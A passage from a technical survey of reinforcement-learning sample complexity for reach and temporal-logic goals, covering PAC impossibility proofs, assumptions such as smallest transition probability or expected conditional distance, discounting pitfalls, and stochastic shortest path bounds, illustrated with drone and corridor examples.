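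Suppose the drone in the two environments has ten steps to land and the tolerance ε is 0.01. The learner can then stop after 3,000 samples whatever p is. If p is 0.001 or less, even the best policy lands less than 1% of the time, so every policy is within the tolerance, including one that always crashes. If p is greater than 0.001, 3,000 samples include a landing or a wreck with a probability of at least 95%, and a single one is enough to identify the good side. For small values of p, however, the guarantee is empty, since it holds only because even the best policy rarely lands the drone in time.

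### A second proof, published at the same time

Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of goals of the form "always stay safe". They note that a modified proof covers reach requirements.

Suppose an agent can either stay where it is or move to a second place and stay there. In one environment, the first place is perfectly safe and the second has a tiny probability of failure at every step. In another, the second place is perfectly safe and the first has that probability of failure. In a third, both places are perfectly safe. If the probability of failure is small enough, samples from either of the first two environments will almost certainly look like samples from the third. An algorithm with a PAC guarantee would then have to favour each place over the other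 with a probability of at least 0.8 on the same data, which is impossible.

Alur and colleagues show that even a requirement that is weaker in one respect is impossible to meet. Their learner may train forever without signaling that it has finished, and it only has to keep the total number of bad policies it produces below a bound fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues prove more in other respects, because their theorem applies individually to each goal without a deadline and covers learners with a generative model.

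### Fifteen algorithms put to the test

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms need more samples when p is smaller. They combined five ways of turning an LTL goal into rewards, published between 2014 and 2020, with three standard learning methods to get 15 algorithms. They first tested these in one environment from the mirror-image pair, using five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination of algorithm, p and sample size, they trained the algorithm repeatedly and estimated how often it produced a policy within 0.1 of the best.

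In the results the paper presents in most detail, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. The other algorithms behaved similarly. The paper describes the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate as growing exponentially as p falls. The theorem's lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p, from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001.

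The second environment was a grid with some cells that trap the agent forever. On the ordinary cells, the agent's moves failed between 60% and 90% of the time. The results were again similar, but no transition in this grid was rarer than one in ten, so it was a weak test of rare events. Experiments like these show that the problem affected algorithms people were using, at values of p that are not especially extreme. The proof is needed to establish that every possible algorithm has the problem.

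### What this means for a particular drone

A particular drone may still quickly learn to land. If p is 0.01, then 300 samples have a 95% chance of including a landing or a wreck. But the operator doesn't know p. After 300 samples with neither, p might be 0.01 and the operator unlucky, or p might be one in a million.

The learner could keep sampling until the drone lands or crashes. This takes 1/p samples on average, and in the mirror-image pair it always identifies the good side. But if neither approach ever has any effect in some environment, the learner will wait there forever. If it instead gives up after a million uneventful samples, it will almost always give up when p is one in a trillion too, and then it has to guess. So even an algorithm that decides when to stop cannot guarantee both stopping and being right with high probability in every environment.

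An algorithm can instead stop when the time runs out and report how far its policy might be from the best. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger that does this for reachability requirements. The reported gap can be as large as 1, in which case the policy might be useless.

Another option is to keep learning forever. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm converges to the best policy for every LTL goal, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proved that one does. For reach requirements, Palasamudram and colleagues give a stronger result. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and it sets both its tolerance and its permitted chance of failure to 1/2ᵏ. The assumption eventually becomes true, and the permitted chances of failure add up to a finite number,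 so with probability one only finitely many stages fail. From some stage onwards, every policy the algorithm produces is exactly optimal.

For a drone with p = one in a million, the assumption becomes true at stage 20. The chance that any later policy is wrong is then at most about two in a million, but the operator cannot know that the assumption became true at that stage.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, call convergence in the limit "close to the best one can hope for" with goals of this kind. Their algorithm, Quasar, converges in the limit for reach requirements without estimating transition probabilities, as long as the agent cannot stay forever among states where the outcome is undecided. The drone with two approaches satisfies this condition, but a drone with a hold action does not. The standard remedy is to merge the states among which the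 agent can stay forever into one before learning starts, but this requires knowing which actions can never lead out of them, and samples alone cannot prove that.

Such small probabilities matter much less in practice for reaching a goal than for obeying a ban. At ten approaches per second, a drone with p = one in a million takes about 28 hours to land on average, even if it always chooses the good side. No operator would want that policy, so failing to learn it matters little. Alur and colleagues remark that learning algorithms for LTL goals often work well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. With a ban, however, a hold action that fails once in a million steps would cause its first accident after about 28 hours on average, and a 17-minute test (10,000 steps) would miss the problem 99% of the time.

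More recent work still needs extra knowledge. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) lists three kinds used to get around the impossibility: which transitions are possible, how small their probabilities can be, and how long a successful run takes on average. Similar assumptions are common in statistical model checking, which only estimates how often a fixed policy succeeds. For goals without a deadline, the method in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) needs less information than earlier methods, but it still requires the smallest transition probability.

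## What knowledge or change of goal makes the number of trials finite?

The impossibility result applies to a learner that knows only the environment's states and actions. An operator can give the learner a numerical limit on how rare or slow the important events can be, or replace "eventually land" with a goal whose outcome is known after a flight of limited length. Either change makes the number of trials finite, though often far too large to carry out.

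### When the smallest probability is known

The most common number to supply is p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability in the environment, or a known positive lower bound on it. The 2019 algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger uses this number to compute lower and upper bounds on the maximum probability of reaching the target. Palasamudram and colleagues build on that algorithm and explain its steps in detail.

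The learner begins by counting. If it has tried action a in state s n times and ended up in s′ m times, it estimates the probability of that transition as m/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the true probability lies within

c = √( ln(2/δ_P) / 2n )

of the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ_P. The learner then replaces m/n with the cautious estimate P̂ = m/n − c, or with zero if that is negative. The cautious estimates for an action add up to less than 1, so some probability is left over, and the learner doesn't know where it leads. For the lower bound L it assumes that the leftover probability leads to failure. For the upper bound U it assumes that the leftover leads to the target:

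L(s, a) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) L(s′)

U(s, a) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) U(s′) + (1 − Σ P̂(s′ | s, a))

The sums run over the next states that the learner has observed, and each state's value is the highest among its actions. The lower bound L starts at 1 in the target and 0 everywhere else, while the upper bound U starts at 1 everywhere. This method, called bounded value iteration, repeats the update to move the bounds towards each other.

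Suppose the hovering drone from the toy model has tried its slow approach 10,000 times, landing 1,000 times and remaining in hover the other 9,000. With δ_P = 0.01, c is about 0.016, so the cautious estimates are 0.084 for landing and 0.884 for hovering. The lower bound settles where L = 0.084 + 0.884 L, at about 0.72. It would have been 0.32 after 1,000 tries and would be 0.97 after a million. The true probability of eventually landing is 1. The bound improves slowly because the drone repeats the approach until it lands, which compounds the small uncertainty about each attempt.

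The learner first needs p_min to handle loops. Suppose a gust carries the drone onto the pad half the time, and otherwise blows it through a one-way vent into a pair of sealed rooms, where it can only fly back and forth between them. The true chance of landing is 0.5. But each room's upper bound is updated to equal the other's, and both start at 1, so they never fall. Even if the learner knew all the probabilities exactly, its lower and upper bounds for the start would stay at 0.5 and 1.

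The two rooms are an *end component*, a set of states and actions among which an agent can move around forever. The learner solves the problem by merging each end component that isn't part of a larger one into a single state. It assigns a value of 0 to the actions that stay inside the component, or 1 if the component contains a target, and keeps the usual bounds for the actions that lead out. No actions lead out of the sealed rooms, so the merged state gets the value 0 and both bounds for the start become 0.5.

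Merging is correct only if the actions that seem to stay inside really do. A drone in a room with a hatch that opens one time in a hundred would eventually get out. If the learner is given p_min = 0.01, it can conclude that an action has no exit after trying it 688 times without seeing one, because the chance of missing an exit that often is 0.99⁶⁸⁸, just under 0.001. In general, it needs ln(δ_C) / ln(1 − p_min) tries to keep the chance of overlooking an exit at δ_C. With δ_C = 0.001 and a p_min of one in a million, it needs 6.9 million tries.

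The full guarantee takes far more data than this. In the proof by Palasamudram and colleagues, the learner must try each relevant action

32 ln(2/δ_P) r² / (ε² p_min²ʳ)

times, where r is the number of steps after which a longer run adds almost nothing to the chance of arrival. Even with r = 10 and with ε and p_min both at 1/128, this comes to more than 10⁵⁰ tries.

### Guessing the smallest probability

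An operator who doesn't know p_min can let the learner guess it. The staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, described earlier, uses 1/2ᵏ in stage k as the guess for p_min, the tolerance and the permitted chance of failure. If the true p_min is 0.01, the guess is too high in stage 6 (about 0.016) and low enough in stage 7 (about 0.008). Later guesses are lower still, so every stage from the seventh onwards has a valid PAC guarantee, provided it runs enough simulations.

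A PAC guarantee ensures only that the policy is nearly optimal. But the algorithm searches only memoryless policies that pick one action in each state, and a finite environment has finitely many of these (eight, for three states and two actions). So there is a gap between the best value and the next-best value, and once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, every policy within the tolerance is optimal. If the best policy lands 90% of the time and the next-best lands 89.9% of the time, this happens in stage 10, when the tolerance drops to 1/1,024.

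Palasamudram and colleagues also calculate how small the gap can be. For rational transition probabilities it is at least

(2D)^(−2|S||A|) × 2^(−2|S|),

where D is the largest common denominator that any one action's probabilities require. For the drone with two mirror-image approaches and p = 1/100, D is 100 and the formula gives about 4 × 10⁻³⁰, which the tolerance would not reach until stage 98. The actual gap is 1, because one approach always lands the drone in the end and the other never does, so stage 7 is enough. The formula is a worst case and says little about most environments.

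The operator cannot tell when the algorithm has reached the decisive stage, because that depends on p_min and the gap, which are both unknown. The bounds L and U don't reveal it either. Suppose p is 0.001 in the mirror-image environment. In stage 3 the learner assumes that no transition is rarer than 1/8, so 52 uneventful tries of each approach are enough to conclude with 99.9% confidence that neither approach ever ends the hovering. There is a 90% chance that all 104 tries will be uneventful. The learner then treats hovering as a closed loop and sets both bounds to 0, so they agree exactly even though the drone can land with probability 1. A later stage will correct the mistake, but the data from stage 3 contain no sign of it.

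In experiments, the algorithm found good policies much sooner than the theory requires. Palasamudram and colleagues ran it ten times on each of nine standard verification benchmarks. They called the theoretical number of simulations "astronomically large" and used a much smaller number, which grew with the square of k and with the number of states found so far. The theorem therefore does not cover these runs. In the median benchmark, the policies reached their final reliability by stage 2, when the tolerance was still 0.25. The slowest benchmark took seven stages. On a benchmark about philosophers competing for forks, the policy settled in stage 2, but the bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

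The number of samples ranged from 55, for an environment with seven states, to 569 million, for one with 1,038 states. In the largest environment, with 27,766 states, the learner saw only 3.9% of the states and still found an optimal policy. One of the nine benchmarks does not test the learner, because the best achievable probability there was zero, so every policy was optimal. The researchers knew the best achievable values beforehand, so they could tell when the learner had found an optimal policy. An operator with a new environment would have only the bounds, which took much longer to converge.

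### Limiting how long success takes

*Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) limits the length of successful runs instead of the rarity of events. It defines the *expected conditional distance* (ECD) of a policy as the average number of steps the policy takes to reach the target, counting runs that never arrive as zero. In the toy model, creeping takes 10 steps on average and always lands, so its ECD is 10. Dropping at once lands in one step with probability 0.95, so its ECD is 0.95. The more familiar stochastic-shortest-path measure would be infinite for dropping, because it counts a run that never arrives as infinitely long. The ECD of an environment is the lowest ECD among its optimal policies, which is 10 in the toy model.

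With a limit on ECD, the learner knows when it can stop a run. Suppose a policy's ECD is at most ℓ, and let q be its probability of arriving after step 4ℓ/ε. These late arrivals add at least q × 4ℓ/ε to the ECD, so q is at most ε/4. With ℓ = 50 and ε = 0.1, the learner can stop every run after 2,000 steps and miss at most 2.5 percentage points of a policy's success probability.

By the same reasoning, the learner can ignore states that are hard to reach. The algorithm builds a model of the environment outwards from the start. It explores a new state only if some policy in the current model reaches that state within 6ℓ/ε steps with probability at least ε/7n, where n is the number of states. If the ignored states contributed ε/3 or more to a policy's success probability, the policy's ECD would have to exceed ℓ. When there is nothing left to explore, the algorithm computes a nearly optimal policy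 for the model, subject to the limit on ECD.

Up to constants and logarithms, the expected number of samples is n⁶|A|ℓ³/ε⁶. This is polynomial, whereas the bound based on p_min grows exponentially with the length of the runs. It is still too large to be practical, since it comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷ for ten states, two actions, ℓ = 50 and ε = 0.1.

ECD can also be very large in simple environments. Svoboda and colleagues describe a chain of n states in which each state leads to the next with probability p and otherwise back to the start, whatever the agent does. Its ECD is at least 1/pⁿ⁻¹. The robot that picked doors at random in the six-room corridor moved through such a chain, with p = 1/5 and seven states including the charging bay. The formula gives a minimum of 15,625 steps, and the robot's actual average was 19,530.

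No algorithm can avoid the dependence on ECD. Svoboda and colleagues construct an environment in which the agent takes ℓ − 1 steps on average to reach a junction with two exits, one to the target and one to a trap. Until then, it can only guess which exit is which. If the agent must output its current best policy after every step, then with probability at least δ it outputs a bad one at least ½(1 − 2δ)(ℓ − 2) times, for any δ and ε below one half. With ℓ = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 449. It holds even if the agent knows which states lead directly to which others, as long as it doesn't know which action leads where.

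The operator can use the algorithm without knowing the environment's ECD. Svoboda and colleagues let the operator choose ℓ, and the guarantee is then relative to the best policy whose ECD is at most ℓ. This is the ordinary PAC guarantee if ℓ is at least the environment's ECD, and a weaker guarantee still holds if ℓ is smaller. In the toy model, the best policy with ℓ = 10 creeps and always lands. With ℓ = 5, the best landing probability is about 97%, because the drone has to stop creeping after five or six steps and drop.

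### When an opponent can stall

Asadi and colleagues extend ECD to turn-based games in which one player tries to reach the target and the other tries to prevent it. For each strategy of the opponent, they take the first player's best reply that reaches the target soonest. The ECD of the game is the longest such time over all the opponent's strategies. They average times only over runs that reach the target. A policy that reaches it half the time, always after ten steps, therefore averages 10 steps, whereas its ECD is 5 under the slightly different definition of Svoboda and colleagues.

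If the game's ECD is at most L, the players can learn it as a game with a deadline of

H = 2(L + 1)/ε

steps. With L = 50 and ε = 0.1 this is 1,020 steps. Cutting the game off there changes its value by at most ε/2, and the players use the other half of the tolerance for errors in learning.

The definition has to be this elaborate because an opponent can make a short game misleading. In an example from the paper, the first player can either take an action that reaches the target 90% of the time or hand the turn to the opponent. The opponent can then let the first player reach the target with probability 0.8 and otherwise fail, or it can stall, which lets the first player reach the target with probability 0.001 each turn and otherwise changes nothing. Without a deadline, stalling is worse for the opponent, because the first player is certain to reach the target eventually. With a deadline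 of 100 steps, stalling looks better, because the first player would reach the target less than 10% of the time. Asadi and colleagues list five simpler definitions of ECD that all give a value of 2 or less for this game, and a deadline based on such a value would be far too short. Their own definition gives 1,001, which leads to a deadline of 20,040 steps at ε = 0.1.

The guarantee needs on the order of |S|³|A|L⁷/ε¹⁰ samples, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten states, two actions, L = 50 and ε = 0.1, this is 1.6 × 10²⁵, or 60 million times the single-agent figure. The players do not share what they observe, so neither can build a model of the whole game, but they do have to cooperate in learning. For example, if the opponent had an action leading straight to the target and took it in every training game, the first player would learn nothing about serious play.

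### Recurrence time and regret

The algorithm in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* uses another measure of speed, the ε-recurrence time. Under a fixed memoryless policy, every run almost surely ends up in a closed set of states that it keeps revisiting. For a drone that has landed, this set contains only the pad. The ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state in one of these sets twice. For the mirror-image drone with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, T is about 300.

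This measure also works for goals that need more than a single arrival, such as "visit the base infinitely often". Its drawback is that T has to be long enough for every memoryless policy, including useless ones. Giving the mirror-image drone a third action that landed it with probability one in a million would leave the environment's ECD at 100 but raise T to about three million, because one memoryless policy always takes that action.

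An operator who knows only p_min can calculate an upper limit for T:

T ≤ 2|S| log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the mirror-image drone this gives 22 million steps instead of 300, so replacing one parameter with another can waste most of the data.

The algorithm explores optimistically by assuming that any action it has tried fewer than k times is certain to lead to success, so its policies seek out unfamiliar actions. It stops when its current policy can no longer reach such an action within T steps. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid had to keep visiting two places while avoiding a trap, with 12 combined states, four actions, T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. For these values, the theory sets k at about 71 million tries of each action in each state. The program took about 40 minutes and returned an optimal policy every time, although the theorem guaranteed only a policy within 6ε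 = 0.3 of the best. The paper concluded that the theoretical k may be needlessly large, and a second experiment on a chain of eight states supported this.

These guarantees concern the policy that comes out at the end. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead limit how much success the agent gives up while it learns. For reach-avoid requirements, they define the regret after K episodes as

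R(K) = Σ (J* − J(πₖ)),

the total shortfall of the policies used in those episodes. They prove that it grows roughly in proportion to √K. "Regret-free" therefore means that the average regret per episode approaches zero, while the total may keep growing.

Before each episode, their algorithm finds the models of the environment that are compatible with the data and picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable one. The agent follows that policy until it reaches the target or a deadline passes, and returns to the start whenever it enters a forbidden state. The algorithm sets the deadline so that, under the favourable model, the agent would very probably reach the target in time. Deadlines grow only logarithmically with the number of episodes, so the agent spends little time on unsuccessful runs. The algorithm takes p_min as an input.

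The operator can stop when the bound on average regret falls below some tolerance, but relying on the bound itself can require a very large number of episodes. With three states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and no deadline above 50 steps, the largest term of the bound falls below 0.1 only after about 1.4 billion episodes. In a gridworld experiment, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than the recurrence-time algorithm.

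Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret guarantee permits infinitely many bad policies. An algorithm could use a worthless policy in every square-numbered episode (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and an optimal one in all the others. After a million episodes, bad policies would have caused a thousand failures. The average regret would be only 0.001, but the algorithm would never stop producing bad policies. This matters little to an operator who cares about a fleet's overall success rate, but more to someone who wants to take the latest policy and use it from then on.

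### Deadlines and discounting

The operator can also change the goal, most simply by setting a deadline, but this changes which policy is best. In the toy model, the best ten-step policy wrecks the drone in about 2% of flights because it drops at the last step, whereas a drone that kept waiting would never crash. With a deadline of 100 steps, the risk from the last-step drop falls to about 1.5 in a million. A deadline therefore adds little risk if it is much longer than a good policy needs, but choosing one requires knowing roughly how long a good policy takes.

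Discounting is more common in reinforcement learning. A run that reaches the target at step t scores γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, and a run that never arrives scores 0. Asadi and colleagues call this a "soft" horizon. With γ = 0.99, a run that arrives after step 459 scores less than 0.01, so a learner that tolerates an error of 0.01 can ignore everything after that step.

Discounted landing therefore satisfies the condition mentioned earlier from the 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues, that runs which agree for long enough must receive nearly the same score. The paper also proves that every computable objective has a PAC guarantee. An objective is computable if a program can read a run step by step and output its score to any requested accuracy. For a given tolerance, the program's behaviour determines a number of steps H after which the learner can cut off every run.

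In its general form, this result does not show that learning is efficient. The proof treats every possible history of H steps as a separate state, and three states, two actions and ten steps give about 60 million histories. The result also applies to several methods that turn temporal-logic goals into discounted rewards. For any fixed discount factors, the goals these methods actually optimise are learnable, but they match the original goals only in the limit as the discount factors approach 1.

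Away from that limit, discounting can favour a less reliable policy. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to arrive after 200 steps scores 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. A policy that arrives after 10 steps half the time, and never arrives otherwise, scores higher, at 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.45. The toy drone has the same problem on a smaller scale. Creeping scores about 0.91 and dropping at once scores about 0.94, so a drone trained with γ = 0.99 would learn to drop, and would wreck itself in one flight out of twenty.

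A larger γ fixes both examples. The drone prefers creeping once γ exceeds about 0.994, and the 200-step policy beats its rival once γ exceeds about 0.996. But if the faster policy succeeded 99% of the time instead of half the time, γ would have to be above 0.99994, and the learner could then ignore only what happens after about 87,000 steps. The right value depends on how long the reliable policy takes and how much better it is, and the learner is supposed to find out both. Majumdar and colleagues criticize methods based on discounting for this reason. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a theorem by Alur and colleagues that no general translation of reach requirements into discounted rewards preserves optimal or even nearly optimal policies.

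### If the number is unknown or wrong

All these methods except staged guessing need a number that the operator may not have. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* defends this by arguing that the number of states and actions does not fully capture how complicated an environment is, and that bounds for learning long-run average rewards likewise depend on how quickly a policy approaches its average. This is a good reason to include the number in the theorem, but it doesn't help an operator find its value. Asadi and colleagues note that p_min bounds the expected arrival time by (1/p_min)^|S|, which is 10²⁰ steps for ten states and p_min = 0.01. They leave better estimates to future work.

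A stronger reply from Svoboda and colleagues is that the operator chooses ℓ and so assumes nothing about the environment. This is true, but it makes their method partly a change of goal. An operator who chooses ℓ without knowing the environment's ECD gets a guarantee about reasonably fast policies, but doesn't learn whether a slower policy would have been more reliable.

The methods also differ in what happens when the number is wrong. If the operator sets ℓ or a deadline too low, the guarantee still holds for the more limited goal. If the operator overestimates p_min, the guarantee can fail without warning. Suppose the operator assumes p_min is 0.01, but the hatch in the sealed room opens only one time in ten thousand. The learner will try an action 688 times, and with 93% probability it will miss the hatch and report with high confidence that there is no way out. Underestimating the recurrence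 time, or the ECD of a game, can invalidate a guarantee in the same way.

Some operators can be sure of p_min. For example, if a simulator decides each transition with a single 16-bit random number, no possible transition has a probability below 1/65,536. For a physical drone, setting p_min means claiming that no possible fault or gust is rarer than that, which is hard to defend. A time limit is often easier to justify. A drone that makes ten decisions per second and has 20 minutes of battery charge will come down within 12,000 steps, so a deadline of 12,000 steps doesn't rule out any possible landing.

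## How costly is it to find a short route to the safe state?

A drone that lands after 12,000 steps meets its deadline, but with an empty battery. Most operators would want it to land sooner, or with less energy and wear. The *stochastic shortest path* (SSP) problem formalizes this aim. Each action has a known cost between 0 and 1, the run ends at the target, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost. Problems with a fixed deadline or with discounting are special cases. Tarbouriech (2022), in *Goal-Oriented Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that as late as 2019 there was very little theory about learning to reach goals, even for environments with finitely many states.

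### Cheap routes, fast routes and routes that never arrive

Suppose a hovering drone has three actions. Powered descent costs 1 per step and lands with probability 1/4 at each step. Gliding costs 0.1 per step and lands with probability 1/30. Holding costs 0.05 per step and never lands. On average, powered descent takes 4 steps and costs 4, while gliding takes 30 steps and costs 3, so gliding is the best policy.

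Four quantities describe such a problem:

- B is the expected cost of the best policy from the worst starting state, here 3.
- c_min is the lowest cost of any single step, here 0.05.
- The hitting time T is the expected number of steps the best policy takes from its slowest starting state, here 30.
- The diameter D is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes from the worst starting state, here 4.

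The inequalities B ≤ D ≤ T ≤ B/c_min always hold, and here they are 3 ≤ 4 ≤ 30 ≤ 60. Every step costs at least 0.05, so a policy with an expected cost of 3 can take at most 60 steps on average.

A policy is *proper* if it reaches the target with probability one from every state. Always holding is improper, as is sending a robot back and forth between rooms 1 and 2. SSP theory usually assumes that at least one proper policy exists, which excludes traps. The theory therefore covers a drone that can wreck itself only if someone can retrieve it at a finite cost.

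If every step has a positive cost, a policy that may never arrive has an infinite expected cost from some state, so the policy with the lowest expected cost always arrives. But a policy can be proper in the learner's estimated model and improper in reality. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026; result first presented in 2021), Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues work out how accurate the model has to be. Let η be the largest total error in the estimated probabilities of any one action, and let V be the policy's highest expected cost in the model. The policy is also proper in reality if ηV ≤ 2c_min. For gliding, η can be as high as 0.033. At worst, the model overestimates the landing probability by half of η, so the true probability is at least 1/60 and the drone still lands.

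### Why cheap steps make learning slow

Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, establish how many samples a learner with a generative model needs to come within ε of the lowest possible cost from every state. In the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs

SAB³ / (c_min ε²)

samples, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With ten states, five actions, B = 6, ε = 0.02 and c_min = 0.1, this is 270 million. Cutting c_min to 0.001 multiplies it by 100, to 27 billion.

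Actions with a low cost per step are a problem because they can take very many steps to reach the safe state. Suppose an action costs 0.001 per step and lands the drone with probability 1/6,000 at each step, so that landing costs 6 on average. Raising this probability by 1% would lower the average cost by about 0.06. To measure the probability to within 1%, the learner has to observe roughly 10,000 landings, which takes 60 million samples. An action that costs 0.1 per step and lands with probability 1/60 has the same average cost, but 10,000 landings take only 600,000 samples.

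Even when the best policy reaches the safe state in a few steps, the learner in the proof still has to check that none of the slow actions has a slightly lower cost. It can skip this check only if it knows beforehand that the best policy is fast. For example, if it knows that the hitting time is at most 100, the factor B/c_min in the bound drops from 6,000 to 100. A limit on ECD helped in a similar way.

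Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs no more samples than this, up to logarithmic factors. It sets a deadline, adds a penalty for missing it, learns a plan for that many steps, and repeats the plan until the agent arrives. Suppose the penalty is 10 and, from every state, the plan costs 3 on average and misses the deadline one time in ten. Its expected cost with the penalty is 4. But when the agent misses the deadline, it restarts the plan instead of incurring the penalty, so its expected cost V satisfies V = 3 + 0.1V, which gives about 3.3. In general, if the expected cost with the penalty is no higher than the penalty, then repeating the plan has an expected cost no higher than the expected cost with the penalty.

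### When waiting is free

When c_min = 0, the formula becomes infinite, and Chen and colleagues prove that some problems do need infinitely many samples. Their example has only two states besides the target. These could be a drone moored to a mast that powers it and the same drone adrift, with the ground as the target. While moored, the drone can stay there at zero cost or land immediately at a cost of 0.5. When adrift, it always lands, at a cost of 1. In the basic version, the mooring never breaks.

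Suppose an algorithm always stops after at most n samples. If it recommends waiting, consider a second version in which the mooring breaks with probability 1/n at each step and sets the drone adrift. Waiting then costs 1, while landing at once costs 0.5. If the algorithm recommends landing at once, consider a third version in which a free lift carries the drone to the pad with probability 1/n at each step. Waiting then costs nothing, so the recommended policy is again 0.5 worse than the best. In either version, there is about a 37% chance that n samples of waiting show nothing unusual, and making the event rarer raises this chance towards 100%. So, as with the two mirror-image environments, no finite number of samples is enough to tell the versions apart.

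The proof depends on waiting carrying no penalty. If each step spent moored carried a penalty of 0.01, waiting for a lift would be worthwhile only if the lift came within 50 steps on average. The learner could therefore ignore any lift with a probability below 1/50, and 150 samples without a lift would rule out a more likely one with 95% confidence. As the penalty shrinks, rarer lifts become worth waiting for, and with no penalty the learner can't ignore any lift, however rare.

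Letting the agent wait at no cost also conflicts with the requirement that it reach the safe state. Chen and colleagues judge a policy by comparing its cost with that of the best proper policy. In the basic version, a drone that stays moored forever counts as near-optimal because it incurs no cost, even though it never lands. An operator can avoid both problems by assigning a cost of 1 to every step. Then c_min is 1, B, D and T are all equal, and the bound becomes SAB³/ε². Very small costs matter mainly to operators who care about energy or wear and are nearly indifferent to delay.

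If waiting must have zero cost, the learner can aim to match only the policies that reach the safe state within some expected time. It then needs a finite number of samples, but the best such policy may have to choose its actions at random. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one action has cost 1 and always reaches the safe state, and the other has cost 0 and reaches it with probability 1/3. If the policy must arrive within two steps on average, the best one takes the zero-cost action with probability 3/4 at each step and has an expected total cost of 0.5.

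### When the agent has to travel

An agent without a simulator faces a worse problem. Chen and colleagues prove that it may need on the order of

Aᴺ / ε

samples, where N is the smaller of B (rounded down) and S − 3. The number can therefore grow exponentially with the cost of the best route.

Their hard environment contains a corridor like the one with six rooms and five doors per room, where every wrong door leads back to the first room. The robot now starts in a lobby, where every action takes it to the charging bay with probability 1 − p and to the first room of the corridor with probability p. Each step costs 1, and p is 4ε/Aᴺ, where N is the number of rooms and A is the number of doors per room. With six rooms, five doors per room and ε = 0.1, p is about one in 39,000.

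A policy that picks doors at random takes 19,530 steps on average to get through the corridor. The robot rarely falls in, but this still adds 19,530/39,000 ≈ 0.5 to the average cost of a run, five times the tolerance. To stay within the tolerance, a policy can take at most about 3,900 extra steps in the corridor on average, so it needs at least a 1 in 3,907 chance of picking all six right doors in a row. There are 15,625 possible sequences of right doors, and the policy's chances of picking them add up to 1, so it can stay within the tolerance in at most a quarter of the possible corridors.

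The robot has a 37% chance of never falling into the corridor in 39,000 runs, in which case it learns nothing about the corridor's doors. A learner that always stops within that many runs will therefore return a bad policy with probability at least 0.37 × 0.75 ≈ 28% in at least one of the possible environments. With ten rooms, the same argument applies to a learner that stops within 24 million runs. The corridor can't have more than B rooms, because even the right route costs 1 per room.

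The proof assumes that the final policy no longer learns. A robot that remembers where doors lead would need at most 90 steps in the corridor, even on its first visit, which adds only about 0.002 to its average cost. A robot that can keep learning after training therefore doesn't have to find the corridor beforehand. The result also depends on judging policies by their expected cost. An operator who only wants the robot to arrive within 100 steps in 90% of runs could ignore a corridor that the robot enters once in 39,000 runs.

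*Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) has a similar result for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Without a simulator, identifying a good policy sometimes takes more than a polynomial number of samples.

### An exit at a fixed price

A robot that doesn't know the way can spend thousands of steps in the corridor. Chen and colleagues therefore add an action that leads straight to the target from any state at a fixed cost J. For example, the robot could call a technician who carries it to the charging bay at a cost of J = 50. An unfamiliar corridor then costs the robot at most about 50, so it adds more than ε = 0.1 to the average cost only if the robot enters it more than once in 500 runs. The learner can find a corridor that common in about J/ε = 500 runs, and it can safely ignore a rarer one.

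With this exit, and no prior limit on the hitting time, the learner needs at least on the order of

SAB³/(c_min ε²) + J/ε

samples. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose needs at most on the order of

SAB³/(c_min ε²) + BJ⁴S²A²/(c_min³ ε).

Both bounds are polynomial, but they can differ greatly. With the earlier values (ten states, five actions, B = 6, ε = 0.02 and c_min = 0.1) and J = 50, the first term is 270 million in both bounds. The second term is 2,500 in the lower bound and about 5 × 10¹⁵ in the upper bound. The upper bound's first term dominates only when ε is extremely small. The exit therefore makes learning efficient in theory, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful at this scale.

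Deciding when the learner should take the exit is also hard. An optimistic learner would expect a low-cost route through the unknown rooms and might never take the exit, which costs 50. Chen and colleagues' algorithm therefore makes the agent take the exit when a deadline passes or when it has gathered enough new data about some action to update its plan. The algorithm returns its current policy once the average cost over many runs is close to the cost it predicted.

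Chen and colleagues did not determine how the number of samples must depend on J, or whether a similar algorithm could handle costs of zero. They expected similar results if the agent could instead return to the start from any state. This would work well in the corridor example, because a robot back in the lobby almost certainly reaches the charging bay one step later.

### Why regret is easier to limit

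Regret in an SSP problem is the total cost the agent actually pays over K runs, minus K times the expected cost of the best policy. Xu, Wei and Chen (2026), in *OPSRL-SSP*, prove a bound on the order of

B√(SAK) + BS²A

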